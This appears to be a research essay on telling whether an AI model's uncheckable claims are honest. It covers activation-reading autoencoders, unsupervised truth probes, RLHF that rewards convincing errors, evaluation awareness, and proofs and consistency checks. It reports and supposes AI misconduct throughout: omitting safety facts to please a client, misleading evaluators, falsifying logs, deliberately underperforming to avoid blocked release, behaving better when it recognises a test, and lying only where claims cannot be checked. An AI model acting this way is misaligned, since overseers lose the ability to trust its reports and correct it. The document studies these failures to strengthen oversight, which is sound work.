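If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and rebuilding from the description gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

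A good score doesn't prove that the description is true as ordinarily read. The two models could have developed a private code, in which a word such as "rabbit" helps the reconstructor for reasons unrelated to rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning.

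The verbaliser can also score well by restating the text the model has just read, since much of an activation depends on that text. Its descriptions do sometimes quote the text word for word. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it might also draw its own conclusions from an activation and describe a thought the original model never had. Even a score of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained, and that fifth could include an important thought.

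The way training begins is another reason for caution. Untrained verbalisers write nonsense, so the researchers first train them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They prompt Opus to say what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text, but Opus sees only the text. The verbalisers therefore learn to write sentences that sound like reports of a model's thoughts by imitating Opus's guesses.

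There is some evidence that the descriptions do more than retell the text. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, which the model then used in its rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and its carrots to cheese, and rebuilt the activation from each version. They then added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's activations. About half the time, the model's next line ended with "mouse" or "house".

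In another test, the model's instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activations and altered the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

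The best test of hidden information used another model, whose secret goal was to exploit invented flaws in reward models. It had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictitious Oxford study. The descriptions sometimes named this study, although neither the prompts nor the autoencoder's own training text mentioned it. Unlike the oracles in the Maria Silva test, however, the verbaliser might have named the study from memory, because it started as a copy of the model with the secret goal and so had already learned about the study.

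An autoencoder trained on a later layer of the same model never mentioned reward models, though it did mention some of the flaws the model exploited. Both verbalisers had the same memory, so memory alone is a less likely explanation. The omission also means that when a description leaves out a thought, this is weak evidence that the model isn't having it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbaliser may report honestly even when the model under study would lie, because the verbaliser is rewarded for capturing the model's activation. That is a good reason to prefer its account to the model's own. But an honest verbaliser can still be wrong. The researchers found that its descriptions contain false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training.

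### Three true claims and an unspoken thought

Suppose the assistant reads a report of the 2019 trial, in which two of 48 cells caught fire, and an email in which the client says it has already announced the switch. The assistant then writes a summary that leaves out the fires. The developer runs an autoencoder on an activation from the end of the summary and gets a description with four claims:

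| Claim in the description | Does the transcript confirm it? |
|---|---|
| The text is about battery safety | Yes |
| The trial used 48 cells | Yes |
| The client has announced the switch | Yes |
| The assistant is leaving out the fires to please the client | It confirms the omission but can't confirm the motive |

The three confirmed claims show that the verbaliser is reading this activation reasonably well. To see how much they show about the motive, imagine three equally likely verbalisers. One reads the text badly and gets each checkable claim right 20% of the time. Another reads the text well, with 80% accuracy, but invents the thoughts. The last one reads the text equally well and also reports thoughts accurately. The chance of three correct claims, assuming they are independent, is

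$$0.2^3=0.008 \quad\text{for the poor reader, and}\quad 0.8^3=0.512 \quad\text{for each of the others}$$

After three correct claims, the chance that the verbaliser is a poor reader is less than 1%, and the chance that it reports thoughts accurately has risen from 33% to just under 50%. More correct claims about the text can't raise that second chance above 50%, because a verbaliser that invents thoughts would get those claims right equally often.

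Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary texts and had a smaller Claude model check the claims in its descriptions. Claims about broad themes were true more often than claims about details. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records correctly identified the subject but wrongly said that the text mentioned a particular source. If the same pattern holds for descriptions of thoughts, a fairly specific claim about the assistant's supposed motive deserves less trust than the broader claim that the assistant is concealing something.

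Most of the false claims were related to the text, so an invented motive would probably fit the situation too. The developer shouldn't trust this one just because it sounds right, since anyone who read the email and noticed the missing fires might guess the same motive.

True claims were also more likely to appear in descriptions of several neighbouring activations, and deleting them harmed the rebuilt activation more than deleting false ones did. The developer could apply both tests to the claim about the motive. But neighbouring activations come from nearly the same text, so an obvious guess might recur too. The deletion test was noisy, and false claims related to the text also helped the reconstructor. More importantly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested these patterns only on claims about the text, and they say the results don't cover claims about what a model is thinking.

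Another method can confirm part of a description, as it did in a test of Opus 4.6. Researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a rigged calculator that returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and this was supported by a separate technique that traces which internal features affect an output. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and was not planning to deceive anyone. This interpretation is reasonable, but tracing the calculation didn't test it.

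For the battery report, the developer could remove the client's email and run the assistant again. If the fires then appeared in the summary, the email probably caused the omission, whatever the assistant was thinking. The developer could also change "to please the client" in the description and alter the activations to match, as in the rhyme experiment. If the fires reappeared, this would show that a representation of the client's wishes can affect what the assistant leaves out. It would be weaker evidence that the assistant had been acting on those wishes, since adding something to a model's activations can also introduce a new consideration.

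## How can the checkable claims differ from the rest?

The engineers can extend their results from the 40 checked claims to the other 160 only if the two groups are alike in whatever affects the assistant's honesty or the accuracy of the tool they use to test it. One group may happen to contain something the other lacks. Training can also create differences between the groups, because a developer can reward only what people can judge. And an assistant that knows which claims people can check may treat those claims differently.

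### Features that compete with truth

Suppose the developer wants a probe that uses the assistant's activations to tell whether each of the 160 claims is true. Nobody can label those claims. One method that needs no labels, which Mallen and colleagues tried on their quirky models, is contrast-consistent search. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It trains a probe to give the "Yes" and "No" copies of each question opposite and confident readings. If *y* is the probability that the probe gives the "Yes" copy and *n* is the probability that it gives the "No" copy, training minimises

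$$\bigl[y-(1-n)\bigr]^2+\min(y,\,n)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. A probe that tracks truth scores well because it gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability near 1 and "Are cats mammals? No" a probability near 0. The method relies on the idea that few other features inside a model are this consistent.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of a question can score just as well. For example, half of a set of film reviews could be followed by "Alice thinks it's positive" and the other half by "Alice thinks it's negative". A probe could give 1 to the "positive" copy of a question and 0 to the "negative" copy when Alice likes the film, and do the reverse when she doesn't. Both terms would then be zero for every review,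 although the probe detects only Alice's opinion. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them.

In experiments, training often did. Farquhar and colleagues first ended each review with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, and ran the reviews through Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, which is chance. A substantial number of the contrast-consistent probes separated bananas from sheds perfectly. When the prompt introduced Alice as an expert and gave her opinion, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the reviewer's. (A model fine-tuned to follow instructions showed an equally clear effect only when Alice repeated herself several times.)

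Another version is closer to the engineers' problem. The task was to identify a text's topic, and the prompt described Alice's general outlook, which affected her answers on texts about companies. Almost half the contrast-consistent probes matched her answers on those texts but were fairly accurate on the others. Anyone who tested such a probe only on the other texts would have thought it was reliable.

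### Testing more methods on harder material

Canavan and colleagues examined whether other methods share this weakness. They had easy questions with correct labels, hard questions without labels, and Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. While training each method, they could not use the answers to the hard questions, the share of statements that were true, or any knowledge of distracting features. These were the main methods:

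| Method | Labels used | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | None | Ask the model whether a statement is true |
| Bootstrapped prompt | None | Show the model examples that it labelled itself, have it label them again, and repeat |
| Contrast-consistent search | None | Find a direction that gives "Yes" and "No" copies opposite readings |
| Principal-component probe | None | Take the direction along which the two copies differ most |
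| Easy-to-hard probe | Easy questions | Train on statements about which of two numbers is larger |
| Combined probe | Easy questions | Train on the easy labels and the contrast-consistent objective together |
| Ensemble | None, or easy questions | Combine the scores of 128 or 256 probes |

Canavan and colleagues also trained probes and wrote prompts using the correct labels for the hard questions, to find out what was achievable. A probe trained without labels finds a direction but doesn't identify which end of it means "true", so they chose the end that gave the higher AUROC, which takes labels to calculate. The engineers could make that choice with their 40 checked claims, provided that the direction means the same thing for the other 160.

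The first test used school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had reached one of the two answers, chosen at random. The professor's opinion was therefore useless as evidence, but mentioning it lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually lowered accuracy by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion had the largest effect because other people's opinions are more noticeable to the model than punctuation or tense.

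The second test used comments from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. Each comment had one label for accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy. This was still true when the prompt asked about accuracy, except for the ensembles of principal-component probes.

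The results were similar for reader comments from a news site. The task was to identify sexually explicit comments, but every method except the bootstrapped prompt gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

The engineers would face the same problem if, for example, the client had expressed an opinion on many of the 160 unchecked claims but on none of the 40 checked ones. A probe might then look accurate on the checked claims while its output on the rest reflected the client's opinion.

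### Too few errors, and questions without answers

The 40 checked claims may also contain too few false ones to learn from. Suppose a toy model has two activations, one that responds to the word "Yes" or "No" and one that is +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one. Before training, contrast-consistent search subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" copies from each "Yes" copy, so that the probe doesn't just learn to recognise the word. If half the claims are correct, the truth activation averages 0, so the subtraction leaves it unchanged. If every claim is correct, the truth activation is +1 in every "Yes" copy and therefore averages +1. The subtraction then leaves 0 everywhere, so the probe has nothing to learn from.

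Canavan and colleagues found roughly this on the mathematics problems when every training example was correct. The probes did much worse than with a balanced set. But when every example was incorrect, the probes did at least as well as with a balanced set. By the same argument, the probes should have failed there too, and Canavan and colleagues call the result surprising.

They then tested a case where a real overseer would have very few bad examples. Each item was a sequence of ten computer commands that either did ordinary work or tried to download and run dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which never uses those sequences, scored an AUROC above 0.75. It scored 0.87 on the larger Llama model, so training on comparisons between numbers carried over rather well to spotting malware. On the smaller model it scored only 0.67, although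 contrast-consistent search could reach 0.75 on that model with balanced data.

Even these scores may be too high. Among the safe sequences, 58% included at least one command written by a weaker AI model, while none of the malicious ones did. A method could have used this difference in authorship to tell safe sequences from malicious ones without detecting malware.

The last test mixed mathematics with political claims that have no correct answer, such as a statement about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to correct and incorrect solutions and middling scores to the political claims. Canavan and colleagues measured this by how much of the spread in all the scores came from within the mathematics. With equal numbers of both kinds, the measure is

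$$\text{relative confidence}=\frac{\tfrac12\,\text{variance of the mathematics scores}}{\text{variance of all the scores}}$$

If both sets of scores have a variance of 4 and the same average, the result is 50%, which means the method is as confident about politics as about arithmetic. If the variance of the political scores falls to 0.25, the result rises to 94%. Every method that lacked the correct labels scored below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. The test is somewhat artificial because the two kinds of statement look so different that some methods simply separated the two.

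Some unchecked claims address questions that have no correct answer, such as "The fire risk is ethically acceptable" in the battery report. All 40 checked claims address questions that have one, so they can't be used to test whether a probe detects when a question has no correct answer.

### What combining the methods recovered

Canavan and colleagues had hoped that combining methods would help. Unsupervised methods find whatever distinctions are prominent in the hard questions, and labels from easy questions might then rule out the irrelevant ones. An ensemble might also help, because if the most prominent distinction is political leaning, the second or third might be accuracy.

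Both ideas worked in some cases. Ensembles of principal-component probes were the only methods whose answers about the PolitiFact comments matched the comments' accuracy more closely than their politics, and they also resisted some of the other distractions. But no combination did well on all three challenges. On the malware task with few or no malicious examples, the easy-to-hard probe did better alone than combined with an unsupervised method.

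The study didn't cover methods that fine-tune the model, or weak-to-strong training, and these might work better. It also didn't cover models that deliberately interfere with the methods; accidental differences alone caused the failures.

### When training rewards convincing answers

Checking can itself make the checkable claims differ from the rest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model learns from people's ratings of answers. The raters have limited time, so they rate some wrong answers highly.

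*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how RLHF affects people's judgements of a model's answers. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five people with experience in reading and answering questions had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

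| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general human preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, if at all. On the middle row, evaluators did worse than chance after the training, even though they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program. The trained models also invented evidence that looked more relevant, and contradicted themselves less often when they argued for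 a wrong answer.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards for correct answers. These models became more accurate, and their errors misled people far less often. This suggests the flaws in the reward caused the problem.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and concluded, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that the experiment did not represent ordinary RLHF. In the reading task, the program cut off the stories so early that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was given none of the story. Neither model had the information to determine which answer was right, so training could improve little except the argument for an answer. When the three reran the experiment, the trained model gave the same letter, either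 A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the reading experiments with a newer Llama model that wrote out its reasoning, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the story as before but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains much of the result, but the original model or prompt probably contributed too.

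This partial replication covered one of the three rows in the table and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming task, the cuts affected only about a third of the problems, and Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that training. Wen and colleagues argued that the limited information was realistic because real evaluators can't read everything either. Chandna and colleagues reply that the original paper never mentions these limits. They accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers, and they say this has already happened in real products trained on user feedback.

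The table is therefore weak evidence about what RLHF usually does. But the flawed setup may be the more relevant one for the battery report, because a rater who scores the assistant's claim about a 300-page derivation is in much the same position as a reward model that never saw the story. Training produced more right answers when the models had enough information to find and recognise them. That condition holds for the 40 checkable claims but not for many of the other 160.

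### Why the errors collect where evaluators miss them

A calculation shows how training can do this even when it makes a model more accurate. Suppose half of a model's answers to some kind of question are correct, 40% are plainly wrong and 10% are convincingly wrong. Evaluators approve 90% of the correct answers, 10% of the plainly wrong ones and 80% of the convincing ones. The developer then trains the model to produce each kind of answer in proportion to how often it won approval:

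| Kind of answer | Before training | Produced and approved | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 45% | 79% |
| Plainly wrong | 40% | 4% | 7% |
| Convincingly wrong | 10% | 8% | 14% |

After the training, the model's accuracy rises from 50% to 79%, but convincing errors also become more common, growing from one fifth of all errors to two thirds. Evaluators accepted 24% of the model's wrong answers before the training and would accept 57% after it.

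When engineers can establish whether a claim is true, they can catch convincing errors as well as obvious ones, and training makes both rarer. Convincing errors become more common only where evaluators misjudge them. The developer would see accuracy improve on the checkable claims and approval rise on the others, even while some of the others became less accurate. This can happen without any intention to deceive, and it is a gradual version of what Friedl and colleagues' theorem about learnable mistakes predicts for a system that earns the highest possible reward.

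Wen and colleagues point out that developers often notice a badly trained model by looking at a few of its answers, but that this may not work here because developers are human too and can find the same answers convincing. A lie detector may not help either. Wen and colleagues tried a kind of probe that had detected flawed code from a deliberately sabotaged model with an AUROC of 0.993, but it did hardly better than chance on their own model's faulty programs. One possible reason is that this small model had no internal representation of its programs being wrong, which would have left the probe nothing to detect.

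### How often models recognise a test

The differences described so far can arise even if the assistant has no information about the checks. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. AI developers have measured it in several ways.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in standard tests with its behaviour in real ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They gave the transcripts to fresh copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. They also had two monitors read the model's original step-by-step reasoning. One looked for statements that the model was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The other looked for any reasoning about grading or oversight, which the researchers call metagaming.

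| What they measured | Real conversations | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy calls the transcript a test | 5.4% | 99.99–100% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| The reasoning discusses grading or oversight | 0.12% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The first row measures how well GPT-5.2 can recognise tests when asked, which doesn't show that it noticed them while doing the task. The copies mostly relied on obvious formatting, such as exam-style questions, and many of the real conversations they mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 write new replies within real conversations, the copies classified only 5.1% of the results as tests, so they seem to recognise tests by how people write them. *Predicting model behavior before release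 by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that the company already draws many of its tests from real conversations, which avoids this problem.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports measurements from the method described in the previous section, which turns a model's activations into short written descriptions. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files, the descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a common test of programming ability, and below 1% in real conversations with users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

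The 26% comes from a different version of SWE-bench than the one in OpenAI's measurements. In those measurements, copies of GPT-5.2 recognised 100% of the SWE-bench transcripts as tests, but the model's reasoning discussed grading or oversight in only 29% of them and never mentioned an alignment test. A figure for evaluation awareness therefore means little without the method used to measure it.

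Nobody can directly confirm Anthropic's figures either, because nobody can observe what Claude believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the measurements changed as expected. They found more signs that Claude thought it was being tested in tests than in ordinary use, and fewer after they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. This is reasonable evidence, but a method that only detected traces of the test's text in the activations could produce the same results, even if Claude had not concluded that it was being tested.

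A model's awareness of being tested can grow during training that has nothing to do with safety tests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) describes part of the training of o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025. During reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's abilities, the share of alignment tests in which it mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, though it had not trained on those tests. Reasoning about grading or oversight remained rare in everyday use. Human reviewers of the flagged cases confirmed it in about 0.03% of ChatGPT replies and 0.01% of OpenAI staff's conversations with Codex, the company's coding agent.

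### Recognising a test and behaving differently

A model that recognises a test might behave exactly as it would have done otherwise. Let *a* be the share of test cases in which it recognises the test. Its rate of bad behaviour in the test is then

$$a\times(\text{rate when it recognises a test})+(1-a)\times(\text{rate when it does not})$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases, except that it never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises 26% of the test cases, the test will show a rate of 7.4%, which is too low but still useful. If it recognises all of them, the test will show 0%, however often the model misbehaves outside the test. If recognition instead had no effect on its behaviour, the test would show the correct 10% at either recognition rate. The recognition rate therefore limits how much recognition can distort the result, but doesn't show how much it actually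 does.

To learn whether checkable claims differ from the rest, researchers have to see whether a model's behaviour changes when it believes it is being tested. According to Schoen and Nitishinskaya, earlier experiments found that o3's statements about being tested did affect how often it misbehaved. The direction of the effect is not easy to predict. In one test, a model can falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, its reasoning about oversight in that test fell from 54.9% of cases to 2.7%, and its misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another test, a model has a reason to do badly on purpose because it learns that a high score will block its release. Over the same period, reasoning about oversight in this test rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

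A model can recognise a test but misjudge what it rewards, which might explain some of this. It might also respond to the stated consequences. When the researchers reversed the incentive in the second test, so that a *low* score would block release, the model's awareness of the test no longer increased during the ability training.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell which of two explanations accounts for the improvement on the log test. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. If its good behaviour depended on those thoughts, it would last only while the model believed someone was watching. An honest record in tests would then be evidence of little beyond how the model behaves in watched conversations.

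### Falsehoods only where nobody can check

All these measurements concern whole conversations. The engineers, however, have checkable and uncheckable claims in the same report, and an assistant could tell them apart without suspecting a test. A capable language model has probably learned that engineers can look up a cited paper but can't observe a battery's tenth year in advance.

Knowing which claims can be checked is harmless in itself, and an assistant needs that knowledge to give useful advice on what to verify. It undermines the inference from checked claims to unchecked ones only if the assistant's honesty depends on it. A clean record on 40 checked claims is normally evidence of honesty, because a dishonest assistant would probably have lied in at least one of them. But if an assistant lies only about claims that can't be checked, none of its lies will be among the 40.

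How badly the inference fails depends on how well the assistant can tell checkable claims from uncheckable ones. Suppose it lies about every claim it thinks is uncheckable and is honest about the rest, and that the engineers recognise every lie they check. Before checking, the engineers think the assistant is equally likely to be this selective liar or to be always honest.

| Checkable claims it mistakes for uncheckable | Chance that the liar passes all 40 checks | Confidence in honesty after 40 passes |
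|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 89% |
| 1% | 67% | 60% |
| None | 100% | 50% |

In the last row, the engineers learn nothing, as in the earlier case where some claims had no chance of being checked. The other rows show that ordinary checks still work against an assistant that makes mistakes. But these mistakes should become rarer as models become more capable, so the same clean record would be weaker evidence if it came from a more capable model.

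The same pattern can arise without a strategy, from training on fallible ratings or from an evaluator simulator. The engineers couldn't tell from the 40 results alone which of these, if any, was the cause.

| Difference between the claims | Cause | Sign that would reveal it | Does more checking help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature that is more noticeable than truth | Opinions, politics or style vary among the unchecked claims | A method's verdict changes when someone adds or removes the feature and leaves the facts alone | Yes, if the checks include claims where the feature and the truth disagree |
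| Too few false examples | Nearly all the checked claims are true | The method does much worse on a set with many known errors | Only if it turns up false claims |
| Questions without an answer | The checked claims all have answers | The method is as confident about values as about arithmetic | No, because there is no answer to check against |
| More convincing errors | Training on the approval of people who make predictable mistakes | Approval rises faster than accuracy when experts check without a time limit | Yes, if the checks establish the truth; more quick ratings used for training can make it worse |
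| Better behaviour in tests | The model recognises tests and acts on it | Behaviour differs between requests that are alike except for signs of a test | Not if the model recognises the new tests too |
| Falsehoods only among uncheckable claims | The model's honesty depends on whether people can check | Lies turn up when people gain an unexpected way to check old claims | Not if people check only claims that the model expected them to check |

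## How can the gap between checked and unchecked claims be narrowed?

The engineers could ask for the report in a form that lets them check more of it. Where that isn't possible, they could see whether the assistant's answers agree with each other, or use a test that played no part in its training. They could also choose to check claims that are more like the ones they can't check.

### Writing claims so that people can check them

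Checking a citation often takes much longer than reading the claim, because someone has to open the paper and find the passage. *Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"* proposes that AI systems answer with an exact quotation from a primary source, name its author and show enough of the surrounding text for readers to judge what the quotation means. One click would open the full document at that passage. A small, fast model would check that the quotation matches the source, and the system would label its own inferences. When the stakes are higher, a more capable model would also look for evidence for and against the claim.

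In the battery report, quotations would make it easy to check large numbers of claims such as "The 2019 trial used 48 cells". They could also make it possible to check "The third simulation run crashed, and I repeated it", if the assistant quotes the relevant lines from a log that it can't edit.

A commenter on the proposal pointed out that it works only when some source already states the fact. No source states how the new electrolyte will behave after ten years. The proposal's author would have the system write such an answer from quoted sources, then compare the answer with them. The engineers could then check what the prediction was based on, but not the prediction itself. Another obstacle, which a second commenter found, was that the instructions for Claude's public chatbot limited quotations to about 15 words for copyright reasons.

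### Splitting an answer, or arguing about it

An answer that is too hard to check as a whole may consist of steps that people can check. Suppose the assistant rewrites its 300-page derivation as 3,000 steps, each of which takes an engineer ten minutes to verify. Checking them all would take 500 hours. Sampling won't save much of that time, because the conclusion depends on every step. If each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that they all are is

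$$0.999^{3000}\approx 0.05$$

A random sample of steps would probably miss a single faulty one, just as it would miss a single patent among 9,000, so every step has to be checked. Splitting the derivation therefore makes the claim possible to check, but checking it still takes a lot of work.

Debate could reduce the amount of checking needed. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes debate as two models defending different answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or another model. If the second model points to one faulty step in the derivation, the engineers have to check only that step. Debate works even better for the claim that none of 9,000 patents covers the process, because an opponent can refute it by producing a single patent that does.

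An opponent that finds nothing provides weaker evidence. It may have missed the patent, and two models with similar training may miss the same one. The judge must also recognise a good objection, and people who accept convincing errors in an answer might also accept convincing objections to a correct one.

### Answers that come with a proof

Amit and colleagues train what they call Self-Proving models, which give an answer and then prove it to a verifier, a simple program that people have written and can trust. The verifier may ask the model questions before it accepts or rejects the answer. It must accept every correct answer that comes with the right proof. It must also be *sound*, meaning that for every question, every wrong answer and every model that might defend that answer,

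$$\Pr(\text{verifier accepts the wrong answer})\le s$$

where *s* is a small number. An accuracy score describes a model's average performance, but soundness applies to the particular answer the user wants to rely on. It holds even if the model is far more capable than the verifier and knows exactly how the verifier works.

Their experiment used the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others exactly. Suppose a model answers 6 for 84 and 30. As proof, it supplies the numbers −1 and 3, because

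$$84\times(-1)+30\times 3=6$$

The verifier checks this sum and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can be larger. A model that wrongly answered 3 could not find two whole numbers that make the sum equal 3. For this task, *s* is zero.

Amit and colleagues trained a small model only to give answers, and it got 99.8% of them right but could not prove any. A model trained on answers with proofs was right 98.8% of the time but proved only 60.3% of its answers. Adding some of the intermediate steps to the training examples raised the share of answers it proved to 96.7%. Engineers therefore shouldn't treat a missing proof as a sign of error, but an accepted proof establishes that an answer is true whether or not the model is honest.

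The main limit is that someone has to write a sound verifier for each kind of question. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) also notes this dependence and studies trained verifiers instead, though these can make mistakes. People are no substitute either, because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly, and a person reviewing an answer may make mistakes.

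The assistant could perhaps write its derivation in a formal language such as Lean, so that a computer could check all 3,000 steps. This would show that the reaction rate follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a real battery. Neither proofs nor the other methods described so far would establish what the electrolyte will cost in five years, or whether the client's preference affected the recommendation.

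### Does coherence leave only the truth?

Even when people can't tell whether an answer is true, they can often tell that it's a bad one. Christiano used this in his 2021 proposal for the French experiment, in which developers can check a model's answers about grammar and definitions but not about tone. Suppose they ask whether a writer is angry or sad. If the model replies that *en colère* means "angry", they can see that it has answered a different question. If it replies that the word *fin* suggests sadness more than anger, it has given the right kind of answer, but they can't check whether it's true.

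Christiano would reward plausible answers about tone while training the model to be accurate about grammar and definitions. He would then add stricter checks, such as comparing the claimed tone with the literal meaning or asking about the same phrase in several contexts. He argues that these checks would eliminate most ways of answering badly, leaving only models that tell the truth and models that invent answers very skilfully. Since the model already has to be accurate about grammar and definitions, telling the truth about all three might be the easiest behaviour to learn.

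The sceptical reader who replied to Christiano objected that training for plausibility tends to make answers plausible, whether or not they are accurate. A completely honest model would pass the checks, but so might one whose answers are coherent but often inaccurate, or a model anywhere in between. The training might then make answers much more plausible but only somewhat more accurate, which would make the remaining errors harder to find. Christiano replied that staying coherent under many kinds of questioning takes a lot of work and requires a model to understand what people mean by their words. The reader accepted that nobody had seriously tried to make the method work.

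A false claim is harder to maintain when it has consequences that people can check. Suppose the assistant in the battery report falsely claims that the cells will keep 80% of their capacity for ten years. It can use that figure to calculate the range of an electric car, the cost of a warranty and the resale value of a used battery. These claims will all agree with each other, and the only extra work is arithmetic that an honest assistant would also do. But the 80% figure also implies something about how much capacity the cells lose in their first six months, which the engineers can measure.

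The direction of an inference matters too. If the model derives the warranty cost from the capacity and the number of cells, correct inputs and a correct calculation guarantee a correct cost. Agreement among the three answers doesn't guarantee a correct cost, because training a model to make its answers agree could change the inputs to fit a wrong one. Christiano acknowledges this difference, though he isn't sure how much it matters.

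### What inconsistency shows

Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team can't win without getting through the group stage, so at least one forecast must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses such contradictions to test models on questions without known answers. The paper suggests this method might also help expose lies, if consistency is easier for a model that tells the truth. However, a contradiction doesn't prove that a model is lying, since it can sincerely hold conflicting beliefs.

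They tested two OpenAI models on 380 forecasting questions, which they reworded, reversed or combined to give 1,220 versions. The last two columns show how often each model's answers violated a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Rule | What it requires | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and of its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
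| Monotonicity | A world record for the 100 metres never gets slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) equals Pr(B given A) × Pr(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Newer models may well do better than these old ones, but greater ability doesn't remove every contradiction. Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any human, occasionally gave very different evaluations of the same position when the researchers rotated the board. Such failures were rare, but a targeted search found up to nine times as many of the more serious ones as random testing did. Fluri and colleagues therefore warn that finding no inconsistencies doesn't mean there are none.

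Making a model more consistent on one rule also doesn't reliably make it more consistent on another. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, its negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

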